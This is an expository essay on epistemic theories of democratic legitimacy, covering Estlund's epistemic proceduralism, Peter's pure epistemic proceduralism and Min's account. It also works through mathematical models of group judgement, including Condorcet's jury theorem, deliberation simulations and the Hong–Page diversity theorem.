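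He adds that a theory of pure fairness gives reasons no role. A citizen who persuades others with a good argument gains more influence than they have, which is a fault under a theory that demands equal influence. He doubts that anyone has held the theory in this bare form.

An obvious reply to the coin flip argument is that a coin ignores what people think. A vote tends to select what most people consider best, and someone can value this without supposing that most people are right. This reason for voting does go beyond fairness, as Estlund says, but the coin flip alone does not show that democracy has to aim at correct answers.

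Christiano's more developed reply is that nobody can coherently want something shared equally without also thinking that more of it is better, so equality means equal shares at the highest possible level. A coin flip falls short because it gives everyone an equal share of no influence. Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, answers with the example of three friends choosing a film. They may be happy to pick one at random, but still insist that if they vote, each of them gets one vote. They care about equal influence without caring how much of it they have. Christiano therefore needs a separate principle that it is good to have a real say. Estlund accepts that he holds one, so the coin example does not refute his theory as a whole, but Christiano must still explain why a say is worth having. The interests he appeals to include correcting for bias, which is partly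 about results, and being affirmed as an equal, which is not.

Saffon and Urbinati, who defend democracy as a procedure, would reject the coin for another reason. They think democratic procedures exist to put equal liberty into practice, and that judging whether they succeed requires no outside standard. If a coin decided, citizens would have no part in making the laws they live under. Bodini (2022) suggests in *Enlightened Proceduralism* that theorists of this kind leave knowledge out of their account because they fear that appeals to truth will endanger citizens' equal liberty. Estlund also takes that danger seriously, and much of his theory is meant to avoid it.

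### The coin flip after a debate

Perhaps a coin flip falls short because it involves no discussion. On this view, everyone gets a fair chance to put arguments to the others before the vote, and the result is legitimate because the process was impartial among them. Estlund asks why the discussion should end in a vote. Suppose that after the debate nine councillors want to close the bridge, five want to repair it and one wants a weight limit. They could draw one of the three options from a hat, which Estlund calls a Post-Deliberative Coin Flip. He notes that this can look even fairer than voting because no view suffers from being unpopular. He objects that anyone who cares only about fairness has to be indifferent between the draw and a vote, although a vote after a debate is probably much better at finding good answers. He does not object that the draw is undemocratic.

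One answer is that the draw is fair to opinions but not to people. The weight limit, which one councillor wants, has the same chance of being drawn as closure, which nine want. A procedure that treated the councillors equally would count their votes or draw one of their names. Estlund discusses the second method separately.

Peter (2008) answers differently in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, pointing out that people use deliberation to form their preferences and decide what belongs on the agenda, as well as to select an outcome. This is a good objection to tossing a coin instead of deliberating, but not to holding a draw afterwards. Even then, the discussion might not last long if everyone knew that a draw was coming. In a draw among the options that have supporters, winning over a colleague would change the odds only if it gave an option its first supporter or took away its last, so councillors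 would have little reason to argue. They would mostly lose the chance to learn from one another, which is a loss of knowledge. Peter agrees with Estlund that theories which leave knowledge out cannot make clear what people gain from deliberating.

### Praising a debate for its reasons

A council might say that its debate was valuable because the better reasons prevailed, without claiming that the decision was correct. It would call the decision rational only in the sense that a rational process produced it, much as the result of a lottery is fair only because the lottery was. Estlund argues that this position is unstable. A lottery can be fair without picking out fairer tickets, but a debate can recognise better reasons only if some reasons are better than others whatever the debate concludes. The council has therefore already accepted a procedure-independent standard.

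The standard for judging a result only has to be independent of the procedure that actually took place. It could be whatever an ideal debate would settle on, so Estlund counts Cohen among those who believe in an independent standard. Cohen writes that "what is good is fixed by deliberation, not prior to it", but he means ideal deliberation, and a real meeting can fail to reach the conclusion an ideal one would.

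Saffon and Urbinati can avoid this argument by not praising debate for its reasons. They can accept that citizens are moved by arguments they find convincing, without judging whether those arguments should have moved them. This position is consistent, but if the farmer thinks the closure is foolish, they can tell her only that she had the same liberty as everyone else to oppose it. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014) argues that this answer is enough, because a citizen who disobeys a law that everyone had an equal say in making fails to respect the others as equals. Estlund replies that fairness is only a weak reason to obey a law one believes is morally mistaken. Viehoff's argument seems strong enough for a disputed speed limit or parking charge, but less clearly justifies a long prison sentence under a law that nobody had any reason to think was better than a guess.

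### Three challenges to relying on correctness

The simplest theory on which good results matter is that a decision is legitimate if and only if it is correct. Estlund calls this a correctness theory and attributes it to Rousseau. He thinks Cohen's definition of legitimacy implies it too, because under that definition a real decision that differs from the ideal answer would not be legitimate. Estlund raises three challenges to correctness theories.

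Estlund calls one problem the problem of deference. Rousseau expected outvoted citizens to conclude that they were mistaken, but Estlund thinks no one is obliged to defer to a procedure in this way. He cites Rawls's 1950 doctoral dissertation, which argues that people can always ask how they know a supposed moral authority will always be right, and that they always do ask. Some writers reply with the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that under certain conditions a large majority is almost certain to be correct. But the theorem requires voters to do better than chance, and a citizen who is confident that the majority was wrong can infer that the voters did not do so this time.

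Estlund then asks whether even near-certainty would be enough. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement about which you have no strong opinion. You know that 999 of the statements are true and one is false. You draw a card that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible. Estlund thinks it is not clear that you now have a very good reason to believe this. You could consistently say that the card is almost certainly right, but that assisted suicide still does not seem permissible to you. He thinks this attitude may make sense for moral statements, but apparently not for factual ones.

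This is hard to accept as it stands, because it would be foolish to bet against the card. But the card gives you no idea why assisted suicide might be permissible, and without that you could not defend the statement to a doubter or work out what to say about a slightly different case. Mill would have called a belief held this way a dead dogma. So the deck may provide a reason for belief without providing moral understanding. Estlund does not have to deny this. He allows that probability may support moral judgements, and claims only that not every reasonable citizen can be expected to agree that it does. If he is right, a justification for enforcing laws should not depend on probability providing such support.

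The problem of demandingness is that, on a correctness theory, nearly all laws can be legitimate only if the legislature is hardly ever wrong. If a legislature gets sixty of every hundred laws right, the other forty are illegitimate. Citizens disagree about which forty those are, so they also disagree about which laws they have to obey. If legitimacy comes from the procedure instead, a modest tendency to get things right can be enough to make all hundred legitimate.

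The problem of invidious comparisons arises when someone tries to show that the voters are reliable. To do this, it seems necessary to say what makes a person good at moral judgement, and any list of qualifications will be as controversial as the claims of a supposed moral expert. Estlund suggests looking at the circumstances in which people deliberate, without ranking the people themselves. He gives seven conditions as examples:

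1. Every adult may take part.
2. Participants sincerely address questions of justice rather than the advantage of their own group, and everyone knows this.
3. They share a conception of justice, and everyone knows this too.
4. They judge arguments fairly, whoever offers them and however large the group behind them.
5. Each person's views are easily available to the others.
6. Participants have had a variety of personal, educational and cultural experiences.
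7. They are healthy, safe and literate enough to spend some time on public questions.

Estlund does not claim that these conditions are sufficient, and two of them raise problems. People disagree widely about what justice requires, as he notes at the start of his paper, so their shared conception of justice must be loose enough to leave most of those disagreements open, and then it may not help much in settling them. Few electorates meet the sincerity condition. In a later overview, Estlund concedes that a democracy made up mostly of selfish, uninformed voters would lack the qualities on which its authority depends. He answers that a moral standard is not mistaken just because people are unlikely to meet it. That is a good answer, but it leaves open whether the laws of any actual country are legitimate under his theory.

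### Epistemic proceduralism

Estlund's own theory is epistemic proceduralism. In the 1997 version, Estlund holds that democratic legitimacy requires a procedure that meets the following conditions:

1. It is fair.
2. It is better than a random choice at producing decisions that are correct by an independent standard.
3. It is the best at this among the procedures that are better than random.
4. People can make the case for the second and third points in terms acceptable to all reasonable citizens.

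A decision from such a procedure is legitimate even if it is wrong, as long as it is not too unjust. Losers have to obey it, but they do not have to change their minds. The farmer can say that the council debated properly, that closing the bridge is a mistake, and that she will stay off it while she campaigns to reopen it.

Estlund's position depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". He thinks a justification can survive objections from a man who rejects the laws because he insists on being king, or from someone who rejects any law the pope has not endorsed. In his later work he speaks of "qualified" points of view, and disqualifies those of people who think their own race has a right to rule. A view can be qualified without being true. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, Estlund says, the state could not therefore use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

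This condition blocks rule by experts. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that knowing better gives them authority. He calls the inference from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy. Like Lafont, he points out that even a doctor needs the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so it needs a justification that they could not reasonably reject. Since reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, no group can justify its rule by its expertise, even if it would govern better than everyone else.

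Cerovac (2021), in *Re-Reading Estlund*, shows that the theory still has room for experts. He distinguishes procedures for making decisions from procedures for authorising them. An engineer could draft the plan for the bridge, as long as citizens have an equal say in whether to adopt it. This is sensible, though whoever drafts the plans has a lot of control over what citizens can choose.

Reasonable citizens may also doubt that democracy is better than random, or that it is the best of the acceptable procedures. Biale and Liveriero (2017) argue in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy* that Estlund's test of results therefore adds little. If citizens disagree about which outcomes are good, the theory can claim only that democracy tends to produce what reasonable people accept as good, and the justification then depends entirely on acceptability. But Estlund can distinguish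 what makes a decision correct from what people may appeal to when justifying a procedure. Citizens who disagree about which defendants are guilty can still agree that evidence and cross-examination make a trial more reliable than a guess. It is harder to find a feature of elections that reasonable people would trust as much.

#### The duty to obey mistaken decisions

Estlund admits he knows of no widely accepted principle that implies a duty to obey wrong decisions of this kind. He relies mostly on comparisons. A professor who thinks it unjust to assign classrooms by seniority does not immediately have grounds to disobey. A jailer who thinks a properly convicted prisoner is innocent should not simply unlock the cell. Estlund argues that this is partly because trials are fairly good at determining who is guilty. If courts convicted people at random, it would be hard to see why the jailer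 should give the verdict much weight.

Estlund's later account of the duty to obey starts from consent. If it would be wrong for someone to refuse consent to a government's authority when given the chance, Estlund thinks the government has authority over that person just as if they had consented, because people should not escape a duty by refusing wrongly. This argument depends on showing that refusal would be wrong, and someone who doubts the reliability of elections may not see why it would be.

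### Queen for a Day

Epistemic proceduralism does not mention voting, so Estlund tests it on a procedure with no vote, which he calls Queen for a Day. For each decision, officials pick a voter at random and do whatever that person chooses. This is fair because every voter has the same chance of being picked, and if most voters are better than random, it will also make better decisions than a coin flip. Epistemic proceduralism therefore supports majority rule over Queen for a Day only if majority rule makes better decisions.

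Estlund doubts that he can prove this. The jury theorem would prove it, but he is unsure that the theorem applies to real politics. In a majority vote, a few evil voters do no harm and a few people of exceptional moral insight do no good, but people of both kinds would sometimes be queen. He thinks these two considerations appear to balance out.

Unusually wise laws may not make up for atrocities. Estlund says that a good procedure should avoid straying far from the best decision, and an atrocity strays further than an unusually wise law improves on a decent one. If one voter in a hundred wanted something atrocious, and a voter were picked at random to be queen for each decision, there would be about a 63% chance of picking at least one such person over a hundred decisions. Limiting what a queen could decide would reduce the danger, but majority rule needs limits too.

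Estlund also argues that citizens would lose less power under Queen for a Day than they might think. A single vote almost never decides an election, whereas Queen for a Day guarantees that somebody's choice is decisive. Citizens could even declare their choices in advance, so that everyone would know how much support each option had. Ancient Athens chose some of its officials by lot, a practice people often regard as entirely democratic.

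Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends nearly the same method, called lottery voting. Everyone votes, and one vote drawn at random decides the outcome. He calls this democratic and egalitarian, though not majoritarian. It would help the permanent minorities that worry Christiano, because a group with a fifth of the votes could expect to win about one decision in five instead of none. Debate would matter too, since each person a speaker convinced would slightly improve the odds of the speaker's side winning.

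Some people will think that any theory that might recommend this is mistaken. Estlund replies that the other theories he considers give no reason to reject it either, since it is consistent with fairness and can follow as much discussion as anyone likes. His own theory at least allows the objection that voting might work better.

### Pure epistemic proceduralism

Peter agrees with Estlund that democratic legitimacy has an epistemic element, but thinks it lies in the fairness of the deliberation rather than the quality of the result. On the view she calls pure epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it results from deliberation under conditions of political and epistemic fairness.

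Peter's main objection to Estlund is that his view undervalues lasting disagreement. If there is a correct decision, then when people go on disagreeing, some are right and the others are wrong. She thinks this overlooks the value of the disagreement itself, which can bring out aspects of a problem that nobody yet understands well. Estlund can answer that his theory already leaves room for dissent because it lets losers keep their opinions, and that dissent is useful because the majority may be wrong. Peter thinks dissent can be useful even when nobody is simply wrong, because people are still working out what the problem is. For example, a town arguing about a bridge may discover through years of objections that its real problem is that the farms across the river have no other road.

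She takes her conditions of epistemic fairness from the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who drew them up for scientific communities:

- There are publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- People respond to criticism, and critics respond in turn to the people they criticise.
- There are publicly recognised standards for assessing claims, which are themselves open to challenge.
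- Intellectual authority is roughly equal, so that wealth or social position does not pass for knowledge.

At a council meeting, these conditions would let the farmer not only speak but also question the engineer's measurements, and the engineer would have to answer her. The landowner's view would not count as better informed just because he owned more land. The conditions would also apply while officials were gathering facts, before there was a proposal to debate.

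None of the conditions refers to a correct decision, and Peter considers this an advantage over the views of Estlund and the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey valued democracy as a shared experiment in solving social problems, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has defended his approach because it treats dissent as productive. Peter objects that people who disagree deeply about values may not agree on what counts as solving a problem.

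Biale and Liveriero value dissent more than Peter does. They argue that citizens exercise their political agency properly when they challenge one another's interpretations of shared values, and that a theory is therefore mistaken about democracy if it treats dissent as a regrettable by-product of imperfect procedures. That may be true of arguments about values, but it would be odd to welcome a lasting dispute about a factual question, such as whether a bridge can hold a lorry.

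### Disagreement when nobody has authority

Peter (2016) later makes the same distinction in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, also using a bridge as an example. A town is deciding whether to build one, the decision depends only on whether the design is stable, and the town engineer is competent to say that it is. Peter thinks a vote would be redundant or perhaps even crazy.

She uses the case to pose a dilemma for anyone who defends democracy by its results. If somebody can tell which decision is correct, that person should make it, and there is no epistemic argument for democracy. If people insist on a democratic decision anyway, they need to justify it by something other than knowledge, such as equality. She thinks Estlund does not escape this dilemma, because somebody has to be able to identify correct decisions to say which procedure best tracks them.

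This last step seems too quick, because people can have good reasons to trust a procedure, such as a trial, without knowing the answers to the questions they use it to settle. Peter grants that an argument from the jury theorem could escape the dilemma if it starts from circumstances in which nobody knows the correct decision, and Estlund could start there too.

Peter's own case for democracy begins with disagreements that no expert can settle. Experts and politicians disagree about whether a new minimum wage will significantly increase unemployment. They have all seen the evidence, none can show that another has made a mistake, and people in parliament, the press and families disagree in the same way. Peter calls the parties epistemic peers, meaning people who regard one another as equally likely to be mistaken. Most philosophers who study such disagreements think that each side should become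 less confident. Peter concludes that peers are accountable to one another as well as to the truth, and that each has a reason to move towards the other's view whether or not this makes their own belief more accurate.

Deliberation of this kind therefore has value beyond its results, and if a decision is needed, citizens may have to vote because nobody is entitled to settle the question for the rest. Peter claims only that democracy is potentially legitimate in these circumstances, not that the circumstances are sufficient for legitimacy. She also recognises that some citizens often know much more than others, and that people may discount the views of a peer who has plainly not done the work.

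### Whether reasoning can be valued without truth

Peter's early theory does not appeal to a correct decision, which raises the question of why meeting her conditions makes for good reasoning. A club of astrologers could have open forums, answer every criticism, publish its standards and treat its members as equals, and still be a poor place to learn about the future. Longino's requirement that standards be open to challenge might let in an astronomer's criticism, but that criticism matters because the planets do not have the effects that the club claims.

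The later paper gives a similar impression. Peter adapts an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which two friends split a restaurant bill. One works out that they owe £26 each and the other says £28. Both are good at arithmetic, so both should suspend judgement. But if the second friend had said £280, far more than the whole bill, the first could ignore it. The natural explanation is that £28 is evidence that the first friend may have made a slip, while £280 is evidence only that the second friend's calculation went badly wrong. If accountability to a peer were separate from accuracy, it would be hard to explain why it lapses in the second case.

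By 2016 Peter accepts that accuracy or truth is the only epistemic end. She holds that good deliberation stands in for seeking accurate beliefs when nobody can check the answer directly, though she still thinks a decision's legitimacy should depend only on the process. This is more plausible than her earlier view. A doctor who carefully follows misleading test results to the wrong diagnosis has still reasoned well, but the reasoning counts as good because it was the right way to look for what was wrong with the patient.

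Pure epistemic proceduralists can consistently accept that there are truths about rivers, wages and unemployment, and that good deliberation has to respect them, while denying that there is always a correct decision about what to do. That position would fit the town choosing between a park and a library, but it fits less well where some decisions are plainly unjust, because a process that kept producing unjust ones would be defective even if every speaker had answered every criticism.

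### Min's strong and weak epistemic value

In *Two Concepts of the Epistemic Value of Public Deliberation*, Min (2020) thinks Estlund and Peter are talking about different things. Deliberation has strong epistemic value if it can reach an outcome that is correct by a standard independent of the procedure. It has weak epistemic value as an exchange of reasons through which citizens come to understand one another and their society. For example, someone on the minimum wage knows whether it is possible to live on it, and others can learn this by listening.

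A theory contradicts itself if it makes legitimacy both depend and not depend on an independent standard. Min's solution is to use different tests at different times. When a legislature passes a law, the law's legitimacy depends mainly on whether it survived a fair and inclusive exchange of reasons. In the long run, it depends mainly on the law's consequences, which citizens have to judge by an independent standard.

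His example is Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcohol. He regards the constitutional amendment that introduced it as legitimate when it was adopted, with wide support. Support fell as the bad consequences became known, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. He says something similar about American drug laws, which may have been properly enacted but have put many non-violent offenders in prison and harmed African American men most.

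But if a law stops being legitimate when it turns out badly, the problems of the correctness theory return once the law has been in force for a few years. Citizens in 1930 disagreed about whether Prohibition had failed, so on Min's account they would also have disagreed about whether the police could still enforce it. Min seems to recognize this problem, since he says that bad consequences and public rejection weaken a law's legitimacy but are not enough to overturn it.

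A simpler view is that evidence of failure gives a legislature a duty to reopen the debate. A mistaken law could then remain binding, as Estlund thinks it should, while people argued for its repeal. If the legislature refused to listen to evidence that the law was doing serious harm, Estlund and Peter could both object to the procedure as well as the law.

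## What mathematical models say about discussion and correct answers

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It is the oldest mathematical argument that many people deciding together are more reliable than one, and it involves no discussion. Anyone who thinks debate helps people find the truth therefore has to explain what discussion adds to a silent vote, and whether it might make the result less reliable.

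### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group that decides by majority vote, and it has three assumptions:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct option, and *p* is more than one half.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

If the number of voters, *n*, is odd, so that nobody has to break a tie, the probability that the majority is right is:

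$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one of them.

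| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, so the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty if *p* is above one half. If *p* is below one half, as in the last column, a larger group is almost certain to reach the wrong majority. *p* can easily fall that low when voters share a prejudice or believe the same false report.

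Voters do not all have to be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a very large group is still almost certain to be right if its members' average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin. But adding voters no longer always helps, since weaker newcomers can outvote better judges. (Giving the better judges more weight is another possibility.)

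### Why independence is a strong assumption

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether a bridge is safe, and all of them follow the same engineer's report, which is right 60% of the time. When the report is wrong, every vote is wrong, so the majority is also right 60% of the time, compared with 97.9% if each resident had an independent 60% chance of being right.

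Most voters share some influences on their judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared surroundings, such as a hot or noisy room. One way to repair Condorcet's jury theorem is to require only that votes be independent *given* all these influences. But voters must then be right more often than not whatever the influences are, even when the evidence is misleading. That is implausible, because misleading evidence is what makes most people wrong.

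Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem to avoid this problem. Roughly, it assumes that cases where each voter is, say, 70% likely to be right are more common than cases where each is 70% likely to be wrong. Suppose the evidence is sound in eight cases out of ten, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. In the other two it is misleading, and each voter is right 30% of the time. One voter is right 62% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 67% of the time. As the crowd grows, its accuracy approaches 80% but never exceeds it, because a large crowd gets the misleading cases wrong. Condorcet's formula assumes that voters are independent, so using it with the 62% figure would wrongly put a large crowd's accuracy near 100%.

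On this account, large crowds are more likely to be right than small ones but can still be wrong, which leaves room for debate to help by improving their evidence.

### Why two options is a strong assumption

Some questions have only two answers, such as whether to raise a speed limit. Estlund points out that even then, someone has chosen the question from a much larger set of possibilities. For example, a council voting on whether to close or repair a bridge may choose the better of the two when a weight limit would have been better than both.

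With three or more options, votes can also split. If 40% of residents want to close the bridge, 30% want to repair it this spring and 30% want to repair it next spring, closure gets the most votes although 60% want a repair. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to many options in 2001. They showed that in a large group, the option with the most votes is very likely to be correct if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. This condition is easier to meet than a probability above one half, but the votes must still be independent and the correct option must be on the ballot.

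### How a majority of poor judges can usually be right

Estlund's epistemic proceduralism requires only that democracy do better than chance, and the jury theorem seems to give him too strong a result. It implies that the majority in a large electorate is either almost always right or almost always wrong. If citizens had grounds to think that the majority is usually right, they would apparently also have grounds to think it nearly infallible, and outvoted citizens ought to conclude that they were mistaken.

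Estlund replies that voters' competence can vary from question to question. Imagine a very large electorate whose members average 51% on six questions in ten and 30% on the other four. The majority is almost certain to be right on the six and wrong on the four, so it is right 60% of the time. Yet the average competence over all ten questions is:

0.6 × 51% + 0.4 × 30% = 42.6%

Estlund's own figures are more extreme. If 10,000 voters are right an average of 52.5% of the time on 51% of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, their overall average is about 32%, but the majority is still right slightly more often than not. Such uneven averages would help little if a theory needed the majority to be right 95% of the time, because the overall average would then have to be at least about 47.5%.

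The majority's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the electorate. With 101 voters, a 51% average gives the majority only a 58% chance of being right, so in the example of the ten questions it is right about 35% of the time overall, which is worse than a single voter. It takes thousands of voters to bring overall accuracy near 60%.

This answers the objection Estlund was considering, but it doesn't show that any real electorate is like this. If the proportions were reversed, with four good questions and six bad ones, the majority would usually be wrong. The 60% figure is useful only to citizens who can't tell which kind of question they face, since those who can would know whether to trust the majority.

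### When sharing evidence helps

Discussion leads people to share the same errors, which is a problem if a crowd's wisdom depends on its members' independence, but it also leads them to share information. Estlund notes that mutual influence does not automatically destroy independence, though nobody knows whether influence among real voters stays within the limits that preserve it.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, built a model to find out which effect is larger. In the model, people choose between two options using pieces of evidence, which can be facts, arguments or personal experiences. Each piece has a number that shows which option it favours and how strongly. On average the evidence favours the correct option, but any single piece may favour the wrong one. Each person has some of the pieces, adds up their numbers and votes for the option that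 the total favours.

Suppose three councillors are deciding whether a bridge is safe, and it is. The first two know the same piece of evidence that it is unsafe, with a strength of 1. The second also knows a piece of evidence that it is safe, with a strength of 0.5. Only the third knows another piece of evidence that it is safe, with a strength of 2. Taken together, the evidence favours safety by 1.5, but the council votes two to one that the bridge is unsafe.

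Dietrich and Spiekermann identify two reasons the vote goes wrong. It overcounts widespread evidence, since the piece suggesting danger affects two votes. It also ignores inequality in evidence, since the third councillor knows more than the first but their votes count equally. A third problem arises when pieces of evidence mean little until somebody puts them together, like the marks on the witness's nose in *12 Angry Men* and the knowledge of what causes them. If the councillors tell each other everything they know, all three problems disappear and they vote unanimously that the bridge is safe.

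Dietrich and Spiekermann model discussion as two steps. Each person shares each piece of evidence with some probability, and then everyone who lacks a shared piece absorbs it with some probability. These probabilities need not be high, because points are often hard to express or understand.

Discussion cannot make a group more accurate than its evidence allows. With five pieces of evidence and the noise level used in the main examples, even someone who knew all five would be right only about 87% of the time. A very large group can reach this limit without discussion if each person has more than an 87% chance of knowing each piece, which is a demanding condition. The two figures are similar by coincidence. The second is the chance above which a person is more likely than not to know all five pieces.

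Discussion makes this much easier. Suppose each person starts with a 20% chance of knowing each piece of information, shares what they know half the time and absorbs what others share 85% of the time. In a large group, somebody will almost certainly bring up each piece. The chance that a given person neither knew a piece beforehand nor absorbs it during the discussion is 0.8 × 0.15, or 12%. Each person therefore ends up with an 88% chance of knowing each piece, just enough for the group to approach the limit.

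### When sharing evidence does harm

Dietrich and Spiekermann also simulated small groups, usually nine people with five pieces of evidence, and ran each set-up a million times. Discussion helped in their ordinary cases, in which people took part equally, shared a good deal and treated all the evidence alike. It made majorities worse in some cases of four kinds:

- People start with entirely separate evidence.
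- People share very little but absorb nearly everything they hear.
- Some pieces of evidence are much easier to share than others.
- Some pieces are much easier to absorb than others.

In all four, a few pieces of evidence spread to everybody and count far too much. A striking statistic or a vivid story can do this in a real meeting, while an equally important technical point doesn't spread.

When people hold separate evidence, a little discussion can make a majority vote less accurate than no discussion, while thorough discussion makes it more accurate. This is the most surprising case on the list, since people with separate evidence seem to have the most to learn from each other. Suppose nine people each have one piece of evidence that nobody else has. At the same noise level, each is right about 69% of the time alone, and a majority vote without discussion is right about 89% of the time.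 This is Condorcet's ideal case, because the votes are independent. If all nine share everything, they are right about 93% of the time, but if only one piece comes up and everyone absorbs it, the majority is right only about 80% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussion in which everybody shares a substantial amount and no evidence has an advantage. People need not share equally, since some may be better at sharing or absorbing evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that such discussion improves a group's decisions, with some artificial exceptions, and their simulations support this.

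### Jurors who speak only when they are outvoted

In one model of discussion, people share evidence whichever side they are on. In real debates, people on the losing side usually have the stronger reason to speak. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models jurors who behave this way.

One model of jury discussion starts with a fixed set of evidence items, each supporting one of two options. The better option is the one with more items. Every juror draws the same number of items at random and supports whichever option has more items in that draw. The jurors vote, and those in the minority reveal every item they have for their own side. Everyone takes the new items into account and votes again. The discussion ends when everyone agrees or the dissenters have nothing to add.

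In one example, five pieces of evidence support the better option and four support the worse one. Three jurors draw three pieces each, and the first vote is two to one for the better option. The outvoted juror then reveals two pieces that the others did not know, and both change their minds. Since all three now agree on the worse option, nobody mentions the remaining evidence for the better one.

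Bauer and Haret prove that this happens in very large groups whose members each start with too little evidence. The results below are for 60 items supporting the better option, 40 supporting the worse, and an odd number of items per juror.

| Items each juror starts with | What happens in a very large group |
|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | The first vote is right. The minority reveals all 40 of its items, everybody switches, and the discussion ends with the wrong answer. |
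| 41 to 63 | The first vote is right and the second is wrong. The few who still support the better option reveal their items, and the third vote is right. |
| 69 to 79 | The first vote is right, and most jurors know enough to keep their opinion when the minority speaks. |
| 81 or more | Nobody draws enough items to support the worse option, so there is no discussion. |

(The theorem does not settle the cases of 65 and 67 items.)

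A juror with 39 items can have at most 39 in favour of the better option, too few to outweigh 40 against. The jury in the second row reaches the correct answer only if some juror has more than 40 items in favour of the better option. For jurors who draw 41 items, all 41 would have to favour it, which would happen to about one juror in ten trillion. Bauer and Haret's simulations with finite groups also show a more gradual improvement than the theorem does. So discussion would mislead a jury of ordinary size over a wider range than the table suggests.

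They admit that the bad range may be more realistic, since few people look at 40% of all the evidence before forming an opinion. Discussion looks even less useful when compared with a silent vote, because the first vote was already right in every row, and discussion either did harm or brought the group back to where it started.

Discussion does better when evidence for the better option is harder to find. In simulations of jurors who start with little evidence, groups usually ended up wrong when all the evidence was equally easy to find. They did much better when evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find, because that option's supporters then tended to lose the first vote, and the losing side was the one that spoke. Mill had this situation in mind, where an unpopular opinion is true and needs a hearing.

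The harm comes from letting the majority stay silent. If every juror revealed everything, a very large group would have all 100 items and would choose correctly. A chair who also asked the majority for its reasons would therefore remove the problem, at least in this model. Bauer and Haret make a related point about ending discussion too soon. They criticise online review pages that let a business answer a customer but give the customer no chance to reply, and prefer academic reviewing that allows as many replies as people need.

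Their jurors are very simple. They never lie, never reject a bad argument and treat every item as equally strong.

### The theorem that diversity trumps ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about groups that search together for a good solution rather than vote between two. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* illustrates it with climbers on rugged ground. Climbers who think alike get stuck on the same small peaks, but when they think differently, whoever sees a way up leads the others on.

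Hong and Page prove that, under certain conditions, a group of problem-solvers picked at random does better than a group of the individually best ones. The main conditions are:

1. Everyone agrees how good each solution is, and there is one best solution.
2. No solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
3. No solver always finds the best solution alone.
4. Whenever the group has not reached the best solution, somebody among the available types of solver can move it on.
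5. One type of solver is better on average than all the others.
6. The groups come from a very large pool and are themselves reasonably large.

Suppose there are four plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and three types of solver. Ann's type gets stuck only at the plan worth 3, Bob's only at the plan worth 2, and Carol's only at the plan worth 1. From any other plan, each type goes straight to the best one. If every starting point is equally likely, the types average 3.75, 3.5 and 3.25 points. In a pool with many solvers of each type, the three best solvers are all Ann's type, so as a group they still get stuck at the plan worth 3. If the types are equally common, three solvers picked at random will include at least two types eight times out of nine, and any two types together always reach the best plan. The random group therefore averages about 3.94 points, compared with 3.75 for the group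 of the three best solvers.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the best solvers were not exact copies of one another. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 2, 7, 11 checked the point two places ahead and moved there if its value was higher, then did the same with seven and eleven, and repeated the list until no step gave an improvement. A group took turns, each member starting where the last one got stuck. Groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, and groups of ten randomly chosen solvers about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places.

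### Landemore's use of the theorem and its critics

Landemore extends this result to argue for including everyone, on the assumption that larger groups have more ways of thinking. She calls the extension "Numbers Trump Ability". The variety she means is in how people think about a problem. In *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, she and Estlund say that differences in people's fundamental values would harm the search.

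The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014 that the theorem has very little content once the mathematical language is removed. The example of the four plans shows why. The best group loses because the pool is so large that the group consists of copies of one person, while the conditions guarantee that the random group contains somebody who can help whenever it gets stuck. If the pool had only one solver of each type, the two best, Ann and Bob, would always find the best plan. Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefit of picking solvers at random, not of diversity.

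Critics have also pointed out that the theorem can fail when plans tie. If two plans are equally good, one solver may swap the first for the second and another may swap the second for the first. Somebody can then always move the group on, as the fourth condition requires, but the group never gets closer to the best plan. Ruling out ties fixes this.

Álvaro Romaniega extended the criticism to Landemore in 2023, arguing that she misuses the mathematics and that the result depends on ability. He is right that the solvers have plenty of ability, since none of them ever makes things worse and all of them recognise a better solution as soon as they see it. Diversity would not make a group reliable if its members made things worse half the time.

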